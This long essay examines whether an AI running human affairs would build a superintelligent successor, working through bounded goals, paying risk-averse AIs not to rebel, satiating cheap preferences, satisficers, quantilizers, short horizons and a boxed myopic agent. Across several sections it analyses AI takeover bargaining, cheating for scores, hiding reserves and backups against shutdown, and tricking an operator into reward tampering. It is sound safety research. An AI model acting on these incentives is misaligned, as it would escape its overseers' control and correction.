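Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that wants only to paint one car red could find more to do. It could make extra sure that the car was red, then build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. If it wanted the car to stay red forever, it might prepare for aliens arriving millions of years from now.

This is a much stronger reason to build a superintelligence than remaining doubt about a count. Suppose an AI of human ability has a one in a thousand chance each year of losing the car for good. A superintelligent successor could reduce that to one in a million, but creating it carries a 50 per cent risk of drift, after which the car is effectively lost.

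| How long the car must stay red | Chance without the upgrade | Chance with the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 50% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 49.5% |

If the AI wants to keep the car for more than about seven centuries, it should accept the coin flip. It doesn't have to do so immediately, since a threat that might arrive in a million years, such as aliens, is no reason to hurry. It could also reduce the yearly risk by ordinary means, such as guards and a fireproof garage. And if it only wants there to be a red car, it can paint another if the first is destroyed. But unless ordinary precautions can make the yearly risk extremely small, an AI that wants to guard something irreplaceable forever, such as one particular car, has a good reason to become superintelligent eventually.

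Goals like this are easy to give an AI by accident. Many of the jobs people might give to AIs in control involve keeping something going, such as an electricity grid, a currency or a peace treaty, and are never finished. An AI that cared about the grid for all future time would be in the same position as the guardian of the car. It might behave very differently if each day it cared only about keeping the lights on that day.

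### Limited but enormous

A limited goal can still require far more than the Earth contains. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that would be satisfied with a single solar system or galaxy. They argue that such an AI could easily kill people along the way, either by using up the Earth's resources first or to stop people from building a rival.

In the break-even model, an AI with a bounded goal but almost no chance of achieving it with its present abilities should accept a high drift risk. An AI in control of human affairs would have a reason to stop at human level only if it wanted no more than Earth can provide. Yudkowsky and Soares don't show that AIs will want galaxies, but proving that an AI's goal has a limit doesn't help much unless we also know roughly where that limit is.

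### An AI that would rather have $394 than half a chance at the universe

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, suggests deliberately giving AIs goals with a very low limit, by training them so that each additional dollar is worth less to them than the one before. If such an AI turned out to have the wrong goals, people could pay it not to rebel. This would be far too expensive with an AI that valued every dollar equally. If it gave itself a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate.

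Their main example is an AI with the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

where *w* is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. Utility measures how much the AI values an outcome when it is choosing between gambles. Here it is 0 with no money, 0.63 with $100 and 0.98 with $394, and it approaches 1 without ever reaching it.

Suppose a successful rebellion would bring the AI unlimited wealth and a failed one would leave it with nothing. If rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, its expected utility is 0.5. Suppose also that the AI sees only a 51 per cent chance that people would keep a promise to pay it. Cooperating in return for an offer of *x* dollars then has an expected utility of 0.51 × *u*(*x*), which exceeds 0.5 once *u*(*x*) is above about 0.98. An offer of $394 is enough, which comes to about 10 cents a day if spread over time at a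 discount rate of 10 per cent a year.

The payment needed falls quickly as the AI becomes more confident that it will receive it. If it were 99 per cent sure, about $70 would be enough. But if it thought it was more likely to succeed in a rebellion than to be paid, no sum would be enough, because its utility can never exceed 1. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their scheme would fail with AIs that were almost certain of winning. They mainly want to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could admit to having the wrong goals or help align their successors.

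An AI can also be too averse to risk. It might steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success rather than earn $394 with a 51 per cent chance. But its risk aversion could be much lower and still be useful. Replacing 0.01 with 0.000001 would make the AI almost indifferent to risk in gambles of around $1,000, and people could still buy its cooperation for about $3.94 million.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that even a clever AI would have no particular reason to give up its preference for $394 over half a chance at the universe, though the preference seems foolish. The AI maximises expected utility, so nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that each look good to it but together leave it worse off. Nor would repeating a bet make the AI more willing to take it, as it does for many cautious people. Someone might refuse a single coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100, but accept a hundred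 of them because the wins and losses should roughly average out in their favour. An AI with this utility function that refuses one such bet also refuses a hundred, so its copies can't persuade each other to gamble by pointing out how many of them there are.

This is a good reason to think the preference is reflectively stable, meaning that an AI able to rewrite itself would choose to keep it. The preference still might not survive a botched upgrade, because goal drift can change a goal the AI didn't want to change.

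It is less clear whether developers could create such an AI. Thornley and MacAskill report early experiments in which language models learned risk aversion at low stakes and carried it over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also found that training could make models of 9 to 31 billion parameters risk-averse in situations unlike those they had trained on. The paper left open whether the models' preferences were coherent enough for people to buy their cooperation.

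Current models are far less cautious than this by default, though the larger ones move in the right direction as the stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid a gamble. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the figure rose from about 5 per cent at the lowest stakes to about 15 per cent at $10 million. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from zero at $10 to about 8 per cent. Two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral at every scale. Thornley and MacAskill's AI would take a certain $70 over a coin flip for $20 million, giving up more than 99.999 per cent of the expected value. Even the version that costs $3.94 million would give up about 93 per cent.

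### The same AI in control

Thornley and MacAskill discuss AIs that people can still pay and punish, but their utility function can also describe an AI that already runs human affairs. Suppose this AI is certain to keep its present wealth, *w*, unless it upgrades itself. Upgrading would bring it unlimited wealth if its goals survived, but it would lose everything it valued if they didn't. It should upgrade only if the risk of its goals changing is below *e*^(−0.01*w*), which is also the utility it has left to gain.

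| Wealth the AI is sure of keeping | Highest acceptable drift risk |
|---|---|
| $100 | 37% |
| $394 | 1.9% |
| $1,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| $2,000 | 1 in 485 million |

With $2,000, the AI has all but about two parts in a billion of its possible utility. The less cautious version reaches the same point at $20 million, still very little for an AI that controls a world economy. In either case, getting richer would give the AI no reason to accept a dangerous upgrade.

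Like the fence painter, it would still accept a safe one. Thornley and MacAskill warn that a flattening curve describes only which gambles the AI prefers, not how hard it will work for another dollar. They propose training such AIs to work as hard when rich as when poor, so that the AIs remain useful. An AI like that could keep adding computers and copies of itself for as long as this seemed safe and didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

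The aversion to loss that keeps this AI from risky upgrades can also give it a reason to improve itself. Suppose the AI has $2,000 but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will take it all. That danger matters almost 50 million times as much to it as any further wealth. If a more capable successor could reduce the danger to 1 per cent, the AI should accept a drift risk of up to about 9 per cent. So this AI would have a strong reason to build a superintelligence only if doing so made its position more secure.

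An AI in control would have easier ways to do that. If it had a trillion dollars, it could lose 99.99 per cent and still satisfy its goal just as well. Only something close to total loss would matter, such as people shutting it down or a rival seizing everything. It could hide reserves in many places and keep backups of itself, neither of which should change its goals much. It makes sense for the AI to take these precautions first and consider an upgrade only for the dangers that remain.

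Some of those dangers might be worse than having nothing. The AI's utility has an upper limit but can fall without limit. At the equivalent of minus $2,000, utility is about minus 485 million, so even a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome would matter hundreds of times more to the AI than all the wealth in the universe. What would count as minus $2,000 depends on the AI's goal. For an AI that cares about human welfare, it might be a future full of suffering. Thornley and MacAskill warn that such an AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent that future, and they advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare.

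They argue that fear of catastrophe usually favours cooperation, because the AI cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it. The mathematics supports this, since an extra $394 removes 98 per cent of the gap between the AI's utility and its maximum, however much money it starts with. The AI would therefore value a small payment it could rely on even in a catastrophe more than an uncertain attempt to prevent the catastrophe. Similarly, an AI in control should prefer dependable emergency supplies to a superintelligent successor that might abandon its goals. But if it feared a disaster that no supplies could soften, building the risky successor might seem its safest option.

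Thornley and MacAskill also consider an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips in the world, including those made by others. Events could change that total unpredictably, and the AI could reduce the uncertainty by taking over. They calculate that this is an extremely weak reason to rebel, which a slightly larger payment would outweigh. But nobody would be paying an AI that was already in charge. It might want more capable forecasting systems to make its world more predictable, even if it had all the paperclips it needed.

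### Satisfying the cheap wants first

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggests in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) that developers satisfy whatever wants an AI has that are easy to satisfy. He compares these wants to hunger. A hungry person may lie or steal to eat, but a fed one has no need to, and nobody thinks hunger makes people bad. An AI might similarly want a high score on each task. Developers could easily give it one, and refusing would only give it a reason to cheat.

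In Mallen's procedure, developers find a reward that the AI values about as much as a 99 per cent chance of getting whatever it wants most that is easy to provide. They then provide that reward as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. If all of the AI's unintended wants were easy to satisfy, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were at least 0.99 times the probability it assigned to the developers keeping their word. An AI that was 90 per cent confident they would do so would need about an 89 per cent chance of success.

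Finding out what an AI wants is difficult. Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences of its own. He also doubts that the method would work indefinitely, because an AI vastly more powerful than humanity could simply take control.

He also warns that once an AI's easily satisfied wants are met, it may act mainly on its more ambitious ones. If 90 per cent of its motives are easy to satisfy and 10 per cent are ambitious, satisfying the easy ones makes it, in effect, 100 per cent ambitious. This is a practical case of Yudkowsky and Soares's insatiable sum. AIs in control of human affairs could reach the same state on their own. An AI that wanted high scores, for example, could award them to itself and then pursue its remaining ambitions.

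Mallen adds, however, that even satisfied wants give the AI a reason to avoid being caught, since it would lose its reward. An AI that is in control and scores its own work has no one to catch it, but a risky upgrade could also lose it those scores. So its easily satisfied wants would still hold it back from dangerous upgrades, even while its ambitions determined which safe ones it chose. How well they did so would depend on how much a dangerous upgrade would further its ambitions, as with the fence and the gardens.

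Developers may also train this restraint away. A satisfied AI might give up after its code fails a few tests, which would tempt its developers to train it to try harder. Mallen worries that the AI could then adapt as people do to a pay rise, so that rewards that are easy to provide would no longer satisfy it. He thinks there may be a basic trade-off between making an AI try hard and keeping it easily satisfied, because an AI that tries very hard to succeed at a task may have to care a great deal about succeeding.

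## Would a satisficing AI remain one?

An AI can also hold back because of how it chooses. A satisficer that ran human affairs might not improve its abilities as long as its present methods were good enough, even if it would have liked more. This restraint lasts only if the AI keeps choosing this way despite being able to rewrite itself, and doesn't build something that chooses differently.

### Three rules with one name

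The economist Herbert Simon described satisficing in the 1950s as a way to choose without comparing every option. His satisficer considers options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough, like someone who rents the first suitable flat they see. Its choice depends on where it starts looking.

Writers on AI usually apply the threshold to expected utility, which is the average value the agent places on a plan's possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, an agent that values every paperclip equally and has a threshold of nine accepts any plan that yields at least nine paperclips on average.

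People also use "satisficer" for an agent that values each of its first nine paperclips but gets no value from more. This agent still looks for the plan with the highest expected utility, so it is a maximiser with a bounded goal, like the fence painter.

In the online discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a commenter used a gamble to show the difference between a threshold on expected paperclips and a cap on how many paperclips count. The gamble has one chance in 10^100 of producing 10^101 paperclips, and otherwise produces none. The average is ten paperclips, which is above the threshold, so an agent with the threshold may take the gamble even though it will almost certainly end up with nothing. An agent with a cap of nine counts the prize as nine paperclips, so the gamble is worth almost nothing to it.

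| Plan | Average number of paperclips | Acceptable with a threshold of nine? | Average value with a cap of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | Yes | 9 |
| Twenty for certain | 20 | Yes | 9 |
| 90% chance of a trillion, otherwise none | 900 billion | Yes | 8.1 |
| One chance in 10^100 of 10^101, otherwise none | 10 | Yes | Almost 0 |

Building a successor is risky too, and an AI with a threshold may accept more of that risk than a maximiser would. For example, the AI with a 95 per cent chance of painting its fence could build a successor that would have a 99.9 per cent chance if it kept the same goal. A maximiser should refuse if the risk of goal drift is above 4.9 per cent. A satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 90 per cent chance of success could build the successor at a drift risk of up to 9.9 per cent. Leaving itself unchanged also meets the threshold, so the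 threshold doesn't determine which it will do.

An AI with an open-ended preference can accept a much wider range of risks. Suppose it would like endless gardens but accepts any plan that yields a thousand on average. If a successor that kept this goal would make a million, the AI could accept a 99.8 per cent risk that the successor's goal would drift, because the average would still be 2,000.

### The game show

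Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, saw the appeal of a threshold. An agent with a target of nine expected paperclips is satisfied once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, so it has no reason to keep recounting them as Bostrom's AI did. But he argued that an agent able to rewrite itself could very easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser.

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so a maximiser serves a goal at least as well as an otherwise identical satisficer. A satisficer that has found a complicated plan for reaching its target could also turn itself into a maximiser and leave the plan to its new self. If it can easily edit its own code, this might be simpler than carrying out the plan as a satisficer.

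Readers objected that a satisficer already on course to reach its target doesn't need to do this. Armstrong answered that staying a satisficer might not be enough to reach the target, and a commenter then gave an example where it isn't. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, he gives her ten.

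Sally knows that she would take the nine, because nine meets her target. Before the toss, her expected total is

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is too low. If she were a maximiser, she would hold out for ten, and her expected total would be

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

So rewriting herself as a maximiser meets her target, and staying as she is does not.

Sally has to rewrite herself only because she would miss her target as a satisficer and reach it as a maximiser. If her target were 8.5, she could remain a satisficer. An AI in control of human affairs would seldom be in her position if its targets were easy, but it might be often if its job were to keep an electricity grid running 99.9999 per cent of the time.

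A cap of nine removes the problem. The tenth paperclip is worth nothing to Sally, so she expects 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself. A version of her that wanted unlimited paperclips could do harm by her present standards, since it would prefer the gamble on 10^101 paperclips to nine for certain. When a reader proposed defining satisficers by a cap, Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser and that the rest was a dispute about words. But the definition matters a good deal for self-improvement. An agent with a cap should refuse risky upgrades once it is close to the cap, while an agent with a threshold can turn itself into one with an open-ended goal, which should accept almost any risk for a large enough gain.

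Sally's trouble also comes from deciding one step at a time. If she could commit to a whole plan before the toss, she would plan to refuse the nine and wouldn't need to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer able to commit to plans would behave like a maximiser anyway. Another commenter pointed out that this is true only when the target is hard to reach. If several plans clear the threshold, the agent can still choose among them as it did before.

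The change doesn't have to be permanent either. Sally needs to maximise for only one decision, and she could edit herself to refuse the first prize and otherwise stay the same. But her rule gives her no reason to prefer that small edit to a complete and irreversible one, because both meet her target.

### When anything acceptable will do

By 2015 Armstrong thought satisficers had a worse problem than wanting to become maximisers: a threshold leaves their behaviour undefined. We expect a satisficer to do the minimum, but a threshold doesn't define what the minimum is. He imagined an agent that can meet its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button. It could also turn itself into a maximiser of almost anything, as long as its new self would still press the button, or it could press the button after sending out a machine to turn the universe into cream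 cheese.

Simon's version does better here, because an agent that takes the first acceptable option will press the button only if that is the first acceptable option it thinks of. But an AI that had spent years helping companies build better AI might think of building a better AI quite early.

Suppose instead that an AI in control picked at random among acceptable plans, and one plan in a thousand involved building a superintelligence. After a thousand decisions, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that it had picked such a plan at least once.

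The share of ambitious plans might be much larger than that. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many kinds of agent, including satisficers, tend to favour whatever gives them access to more outcomes. Their simplest example is a cut-down game of Pac-Man with three outcomes. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost eats him, or right, where he survives and can have either a cherry or an apple.

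Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to him, in any of the six possible orders. A maximiser picks the outcome worth 10. The satisficer in this example picks at random between the two outcomes worth at least 3.

| Value of being eaten | Number of arrangements | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Never | Half the time |
| 5 | 2 | Always | Half the time |
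| 0 | 2 | Always | Always |

No arrangement makes the satisficer more likely to die than to survive, and two make it certain to survive. Across all six arrangements, both agents survive two-thirds of the time on average, because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to be alive.

The general theorem applies to any "retargetable" agent. Roughly, this means that if the agent picks an outcome from a small set, swapping the values it gives to outcomes could make it pick from a larger set instead. If the larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller one, at least *n* times as many arrangements of values favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Staying alive and gaining power usually make more outcomes reachable, so most arrangements favour them. If greater ability did the same, most arrangements would also favour self-improvement, even for an agent that accepts any outcome above a threshold.

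But this depends on the agent choosing among final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli point out that picking a destination at random and driving there is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. An AI that picks any acceptable future and then works out how to reach it may need enormous power to get there, while one that takes the first acceptable step available probably won't. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents less worrying, but also less useful, when their values merely redirect their immediate actions.

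Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real AIs from theorems of this kind. He mainly criticises an earlier theorem about maximisers by Turner and others, but he expects many of his objections to apply to its successors. One objection is that the theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent could want both without wanting to disempower humanity.

Another concerns Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that designers imagine putting in place of the single shut-down state. An AI in Dreamland only counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland contains more states than the rest of the AI's world, so the theorem's logic implies that most arrangements of values would favour going there. If AIs really would go, designers could easily make them safe. But a sensible AI might see that all the sheep-counting states amount to much the same thing, in which case counting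 states is a poor guide to what it would do.

Thorstad also argues that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about the agent with its actual values. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We can describe a version of him with those preferences swapped, and many more versions that prefer blackmail or murder, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Likewise, a well-trained AI might be in no danger of having most of the values that the theorem counts.

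This last objection is weaker against a satisficer that chooses at random, because even its actual values leave many plans equally acceptable. The Dreamland objection remains serious. To say that one acceptable plan in a thousand involves building a superintelligence, we need a way to divide the possibilities into separate plans, and a different division could make it one in ten or one in a billion. The theorem doesn't determine which division a real AI would use.

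### Lazy minds and hard-working servants

An AI that never rewrites itself could still build a maximiser as a tool, which a commenter on Armstrong's post regarded as the real problem with satisficers. A machine that gathers resources without limit is often a simple and effective way to reach a modest target, and it may keep gathering them after its maker is satisfied. Another commenter added that the tool needn't be a maximiser, since a paperclip factory that copies itself would be dangerous enough.

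Capping utility doesn't solve this. If the fence painter's only goal is a painted fence, it has no reason to object to a servant that paints the fence and then goes on to paint the rest of the world. It would have a reason only if the servant might ruin the fence, or if its goals also covered the rest of the world.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a lazy person who hates doing more work than necessary. He seems safe to be around until he sees a reasonable chance to create a much harder-working servant that will do everything for him from then on. Someone who doesn't mind work, but stops once each job is done, might also find building the servant about as easy as doing the job.

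They add that laziness limits effort, not results, since a more capable mind gets more done with the same effort. They ask people who say they have no vast ambitions what they would do with a genie that granted wishes without nasty surprises, and whether they would really not consider wiping out malaria.

For an AI of roughly human ability, though, a superintelligent servant is hard to build and unsafe to own. As Salib argued, the AI would have to solve the alignment problem before it could rely on the servant to do what it wanted. That is a lot of work just to get one fence painted, and an AI in control would already have people and ordinary machines to paint it. Building a servant becomes tempting when it is easy and the AI either trusts the servant or doesn't care what else it does. If research made it easy for a ruling AI to get a more capable system, a satisficing threshold would give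 it no reason not to.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that restraint is a less natural way for a mind to work than maximising. They predict that even a huge international effort to train an AI not to overdo things, with penalties for trying too hard or persisting too long, would produce only a superficial fix. They expect that fix to fail as the AI grew more capable, reflected on itself and changed itself. In their view, "Push on reality in the following direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than any version that pushes only a little. The restrained version needs extra clauses about not pushing too hard, not building anything else that pushes harder, and not being too zealous about pushing exactly the right amount.

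Armstrong's argument gives this some support. A satisficer can become a maximiser without breaking its own rule, but a maximiser normally has no reason to become a satisficer. So a satisficer that rewrites itself many times will probably become a maximiser eventually and remain one.

The claim seems too strong if it covers restraint in general. A cap on utility is very simple, and the risk-averse preferences that Thornley and MacAskill describe appear to be stable even though they make an AI turn down a 50% chance of getting the universe. Restraint looks fragile when an AI wants more without limit and has a separate rule against trying too hard. Yudkowsky and Soares present their view as a recurring lesson of research, not as a proof, and their prediction is about AI that developers have pushed to the point of curing cancer and beyond. An AI that stopped at human level might never reach the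 stage at which they are most confident that its laziness would fail. But it would still need a reason to object to a maximiser, and being satisfied with "good enough" doesn't give it one.

### Forbidding too much as well as too little

An AI that only has to meet a threshold can still maximise, because the threshold sets no upper limit. In *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong considered agents that want their expected utility to fall within a band, so that overshooting it is as bad as falling short.

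In his example, the agent wants an average between 4 and 6 and has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. Chance removes one action, and the agent picks between the remaining two. It can get an average of exactly 5 by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. A maximiser could never choose like this, because these preferences are circular. Every fixed set of choices that isn't circular gives an average outside the agent's target range, so the agent has a good reason not to become a maximiser.

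The agent may not stay this way, however. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11 instead. The circular plan still averages 5, but if chance removes the 11, the agent can't reach the band with the remaining 0 and 4, so it would want to commit to the circular plan in advance. In the discussion of his post, Armstrong called such agents highly unstable and expected them to rewrite themselves into something else very quickly.

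They also have an odd reason to avoid information. An agent that wants to be between 40 and 60 per cent sure of something may refuse to watch a video that would make it certain. The band doesn't rule out extreme plans either, because an agent can achieve an average within it by tossing a coin to choose between an extreme plan and a useless one.

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has tried to design agents that aim for a set level without behaving so wildly. The designers give the agent an "aspiration", such as collecting 14 apples on average, which it must meet but not exceed. Heitzig and his colleagues proved that an agent with an accurate model of the world can do this whenever the aspiration lies between the lowest and highest averages it could achieve.

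The easiest method is to mix maximising and minimising at random, which they point out would be catastrophic. An AI told to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level might toss a weighted coin between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their own method works one step at a time:

1. The agent picks one action that it expects to leave it at or below its aspiration, and one that it expects to leave it at or above.
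2. It chooses between the two at random, with the odds set so that the average comes out exactly right.
3. It sees what happens, adjusts its aspiration to fit what is still possible, and repeats the process.

Usually only one or a few plans will achieve the highest possible average, but many will achieve a middling one. Designers can use that freedom to steer the agent towards safer plans, although it is hard to say in general which plans are safe. The researchers tested two simple rules for avoiding extreme actions, both based on looking no more than one step ahead. Their agent wanted 14 apples within a week and could pick at most six a day. Under one rule, it picked the maximum on each of the first two days, and under the other, it picked nothing for four days and then had to pick the maximum on each of the last two.

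An agent like this can't hand its decisions to a maximiser pursuing the same measure, because the maximiser would overshoot the aspiration. But it might still cause other agents to maximise something else, such as their own profits, while pursuing its 14 apples. Heitzig and his colleagues acknowledge that their agent might outsource maximisation in some way, but left a rule against this outside the project's scope. Their method also requires designers to write the decision rule by hand, which excludes AIs that consist of a single large trained network. It therefore gives little reason to expect restraint from systems that companies train in the usual way.

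*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to goals with several measures at once. It also describes a change to how the agent updates its aspiration, which makes the agent behave like a quantilizer when there is only one measure. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed quantilizers some years earlier as a more exact form of satisficing.

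A quantilizer starts from a "base distribution", a list of possible actions, each with a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps, say, the top 10 per cent of the distribution, and picks one of those actions at random, weighted by their original probabilities. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, the result is a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It does better than a typical person while mostly avoiding plans that no person would consider.

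Taylor proved a limit on how much harm this can do. Keeping only the top tenth of the distribution makes any remaining action at most ten times as likely as before. If actions do some hidden harm that the AI's goal ignores, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, or 100 times for a quantilizer that keeps the top hundredth. No other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves more of the AI's goal.

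This also deals with the problem of the hard-working servant, at least partly. Maximising is a good way to clear a threshold, but not to pick at random from a list of fairly normal actions. If people in the AI's position would hand their decisions to a maximiser only once in a million choices, a quantilizer that keeps the top hundredth of actions will do so at most once in 10,000. The same limit applies to rewriting itself as a maximiser.

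A risk of one in 10,000 per decision adds up for an AI that makes many decisions. At ten important choices a day, it would make 10,000 in less than three years, and the chance that it had built a maximiser by then could be as high as 63 per cent. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers do badly. They also do badly when normal actions tend to have very good or very bad results, which would often be true for an AI that ran a government.

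Whether a quantilizer would stop short of building superintelligence depends on its base distribution. MIRI hoped that dangerous plans would be bizarre under that distribution, but people don't regard building more capable AI as bizarre, since thousands of them do it for a living and governments and investors encourage them. A quantilizer that imitated people with power over AI development might build a superintelligence at least as readily as they would. Designers could use the behaviour of more cautious people instead, but they would have to find enough examples of such people running a country.

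## Would an AI that cares only about the near future bother to improve itself?

A short horizon should discourage an AI from making slow improvements to itself but not quick ones, just as a stallholder with no time to train an apprentice may still spend five minutes sharpening her knives. How much this restrains AIs depends on how fast they can improve themselves and on what counts as the near future.

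### Four kinds of short horizon

An AI with a fixed deadline cares only about what happens up to a certain date. An AI with a moving window always cares about, say, the next 30 days. An AI that discounts steeply cares about every future day, but gives each one less weight than the day before. An AI might also care only about the current episode, which is the period over which developers score it in training or, once it is in use, the task at hand.

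| Kind of horizon | What the AI cares about on 1 June | What it cares about on 20 June |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline of 30 June | 1 to 30 June | 20 to 30 June |
| Moving window of 30 days | 1 to 30 June | 20 June to 19 July |
| Value halves every week | Every day from 1 June, with 8 June at half weight | Every day from 20 June, with 27 June at half weight |
| Current episode | The rest of today's task | The rest of whatever task it has then |

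The AI with a deadline has less reason to improve itself as June goes on, while the AI with a moving window has as much reason on the 20th as on the 1st.

The online post *IID vs Myopia* distinguishes caring only about the current episode from being in a setting where nothing carries over from one episode to the next. An AI in such a setting gains nothing from plans that span several episodes, so it may look short-sighted whatever it cares about. AIs in control of human affairs would be in a different setting, because a factory they built during one task would still be there for the next.

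### How quickly an improvement has to pay

Suppose an AI cares equally about each of the next *H* days and produces one unit a day of whatever it values. If it just works, it gets *H* units. If it spends *L* days improving itself, produces nothing meanwhile, and then works *m* times as fast, it gets *m* × (*H* − *L*). The improvement is therefore worthwhile only if

*m* > *H* / (*H* − *L*)

If an AI's concern for future output halves with every seven days it has to wait, spending *L* days on improvement delays all its output by *L* days and so divides the value of that output by 2^(*L*/7). The improvement is worthwhile only if it multiplies output by a factor *m* greater than 2^(*L*/7).

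| Days spent improving | Output must multiply by more than (30-day horizon) | Output must multiply by more than (value halves weekly) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 7.2 |
| 29 | 30 | 18 |
| 30 | Never worthwhile | 20 |
| 70 | Never worthwhile | 1,024 |

A short horizon discourages slow self-improvement far more than fast self-improvement. An AI that cares only about the next 30 days should refuse to build a chip factory, however good the chips would be, but should accept a one-day change to its software that adds 4 per cent to its output. Starting more copies of itself on computers it already controls might take minutes, so even an AI that cares only about today could justify it.

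Fast improvements can also make slower ones worthwhile. A 40-day project is useless to the AI with the 30-day horizon. But if a one-day change doubled the speed of its research, the same project would take 20 days, and would be worthwhile if it more than tripled the AI's output.

The sum also assumes that the AI stops all other work while it improves itself. If it diverts only a fraction *f* of its resources, the condition becomes

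*m* > 1 + *f* × *L* / (*H* − *L*)

A 20-day project that diverts a tenth of the AI's resources needs to raise output by only 20 per cent to break even. A project that finishes after the window closes is still worthless, however few resources it takes. Steep discounting has no such cut-off. For the AI whose concern halves with each week ahead, a 70-day project that takes a tenth of its resources has to multiply output about 103-fold, but one that takes a thousandth only has to double it. An AI that controlled a whole economy could run a serious research programme on a thousandth of its resources, so steep discounting might hold it back very little.

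*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) applies similar reasoning to the ways an AI might gain from influencing people. It notes that an AI may have time to change what people want but not enough time afterwards to make up for what it gave up to do so. Shortening the AI's time horizon removes some incentives to influence people but not all of them, because some kinds of influence benefit the AI immediately. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), similarly suggests that, in its mathematical models, the most impatient agents may tend to gather power they can use at once, while the most patient agents may tend to gather power they can use later.

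In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith argues that if seizing power would take at least six months, an AI that cares only about its reward over a shorter period has little reason to try. He adds that the more people are reassured by such a limit, the more they need to make sure it really holds. AIs that already had control would not need those six months, only enough time to improve themselves.

### A short-sighted AI in a sealed room

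An AI with a short horizon may still acquire whatever helps it before the horizon ends. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) address this by placing a hypothetical AI, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), on a computer in a sealed room. It displays text to a human operator in the room, who types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets no reward for the remaining steps.

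The AI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode is over. By then the AI has received all the reward it cares about, so it has nothing to gain from power outside the room, or from persuading the operator to build a more capable successor after leaving.

However, the AI also has to believe this. It might suspect that its true reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, even if that number changes later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the AI's experience exactly as well as the correct one. An AI that suspected this would have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that eventually altered the memory.

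Cohen and colleagues therefore make the AI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut takes less memory than tracking it. An AI that believes the outside world is frozen has no reason to try to change it.

They prove two main results. First, the AI eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when the AI expects to learn enough from this. They suspect it would do vastly better than any person. Second, its designers can make it as likely as they want that the AI eventually settles on theories in which nothing it does to the outside world affects its current reward, by making the penalty on memory severe enough.

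The first result assumes that the true description of the world is among the theories the AI considers. To guarantee this, the AI has to consider so many theories that nobody could run it, and the paper calls the design "wildly intractable". The second result also assumes that accurate theories which let outside events affect the reward take more memory than the true theory does. A longer version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), looks for evidence of this in successful programs for ten simulated control tasks. Programs for tasks with more variables generally used wider neural networks, from 8 units for a pendulum with 3 variables to 1,600 for a two-legged walker with 24. The paper treats this evidence as preliminary. An easier walking task also had 24 variables but needed only 400 units, so the number of variables is not the only thing that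 affects the width needed.

The proof doesn't apply to the AI's behavior before it settles on a harmless theory. Cohen and colleagues also assume that nobody tampers with the computer, so the result doesn't cover an AI that can rewrite its own program.

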